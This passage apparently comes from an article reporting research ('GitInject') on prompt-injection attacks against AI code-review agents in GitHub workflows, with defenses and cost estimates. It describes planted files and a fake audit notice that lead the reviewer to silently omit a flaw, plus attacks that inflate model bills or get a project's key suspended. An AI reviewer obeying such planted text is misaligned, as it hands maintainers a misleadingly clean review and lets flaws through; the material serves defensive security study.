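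That comparison is good evidence that the file caused the omission. Versions of the attack also worked against Codex and Gemini, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. All the attacks used the same kind of subtle flaw, so they don't show whether a planted file could hide something more obvious, such as a line that sends passwords to a stranger.

Prompt injection can still make the reviewer leave out a comment it should have made. Isolating credentials doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't use a secret or a shell command. Filtering the output doesn't help either, because the omission leaves nothing to remove. Maintainers would see a normal review with some sensible minor suggestions.

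A manipulated review can be worse than no review. If the AI reviewer notices a flaw with probability a, and a maintainer independently notices it with probability h, the chance that both miss it is:

(1 − a) × (1 − h)

If the AI reviewer catches 70 per cent of flaws and the maintainer catches 50 per cent of those it misses (both figures are invented), 15 per cent of flaws get through. A planted file that stops the reviewer from catching any flaws raises this to 50 per cent, the same as having no AI reviewer. But a maintainer who sees a clean review may read the code less carefully. If the maintainer then catches only 20 per cent of flaws, 80 per cent get through.

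Projects can keep outsiders' configuration files away from the reviewer. In GitInject, removing Markdown files stopped all three versions of the attack that relied on a Markdown file, but the reviewer then couldn't check changes to the documentation. It also didn't stop a version that put a fake audit notice in the pull request's description. Skipping the review when a pull request changes only CLAUDE.md wouldn't work, because the attacker can include a source file as well. The filter also has to be updated as agents start loading new file formats.

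For projects that accept outside contributions, the researchers recommend having a person review changes the AI has approved, or limiting the AI to giving advice. Both measures leave the decision to a person, though the AI's review may still be wrong. Maintainers save less time than they hoped, because they have to read security-sensitive code as if nobody had reviewed it.

### Running up the bill

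An outsider can also waste the project's money without learning anything from the job. GitInject's cost attack uses a pull request description of the maximum length GitHub allows, which is about 22,100 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, and asks for a very long answer. The researchers had set a limit of 32,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a single exchange would cost:

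22,100 × $0.000005 + 32,000 × $0.000025 ≈ $0.91

The measured cost was $1.11 per pull request. Anthropic's action resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the project pays for the same description several times. For the same reason, a run in which the model refused still cost $0.32, so a model that resists prompt injection reduces the bill but doesn't eliminate it. That $0.32 would pay for 64,000 input tokens, nearly three times the length of the description.

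Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111 in model charges and use 400 minutes of GitHub's machine time. They calculated this from single runs and did not carry out the campaign. GitHub might also slow or block an account that opened so many pull requests. Theft of a key is much more expensive. An attacker would need about 74,000 pull requests, at $1.11 each, to match the $82,314 that the three-person company lost in two days.

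A workflow can limit the cost by checking the length of the description before it calls the model, but this would reject some large, legitimate pull requests. Running the reviewer only for trusted authors also works, but this excludes outsiders. A separate program could screen the text first, though this adds delay and expense.

The researchers also describe an attack that they left untested for legal and ethical reasons. An outsider could repeatedly submit material that the model provider prohibits until the provider suspends the project's key. The review job would then fail without posting a comment, and maintainers might mistake this for a temporary fault. The researchers rate the severity as low because the attack would be easy to notice and might not work. A separate key for each repository would limit the disruption but give maintainers more keys to manage.

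A spending limit is the simplest protection against a large bill, and GitHub Agentic Workflows now includes budget controls. But when the limit is reached, reviews stop for everyone. An attacker could use up a $20 monthly budget with about 18 pull requests.
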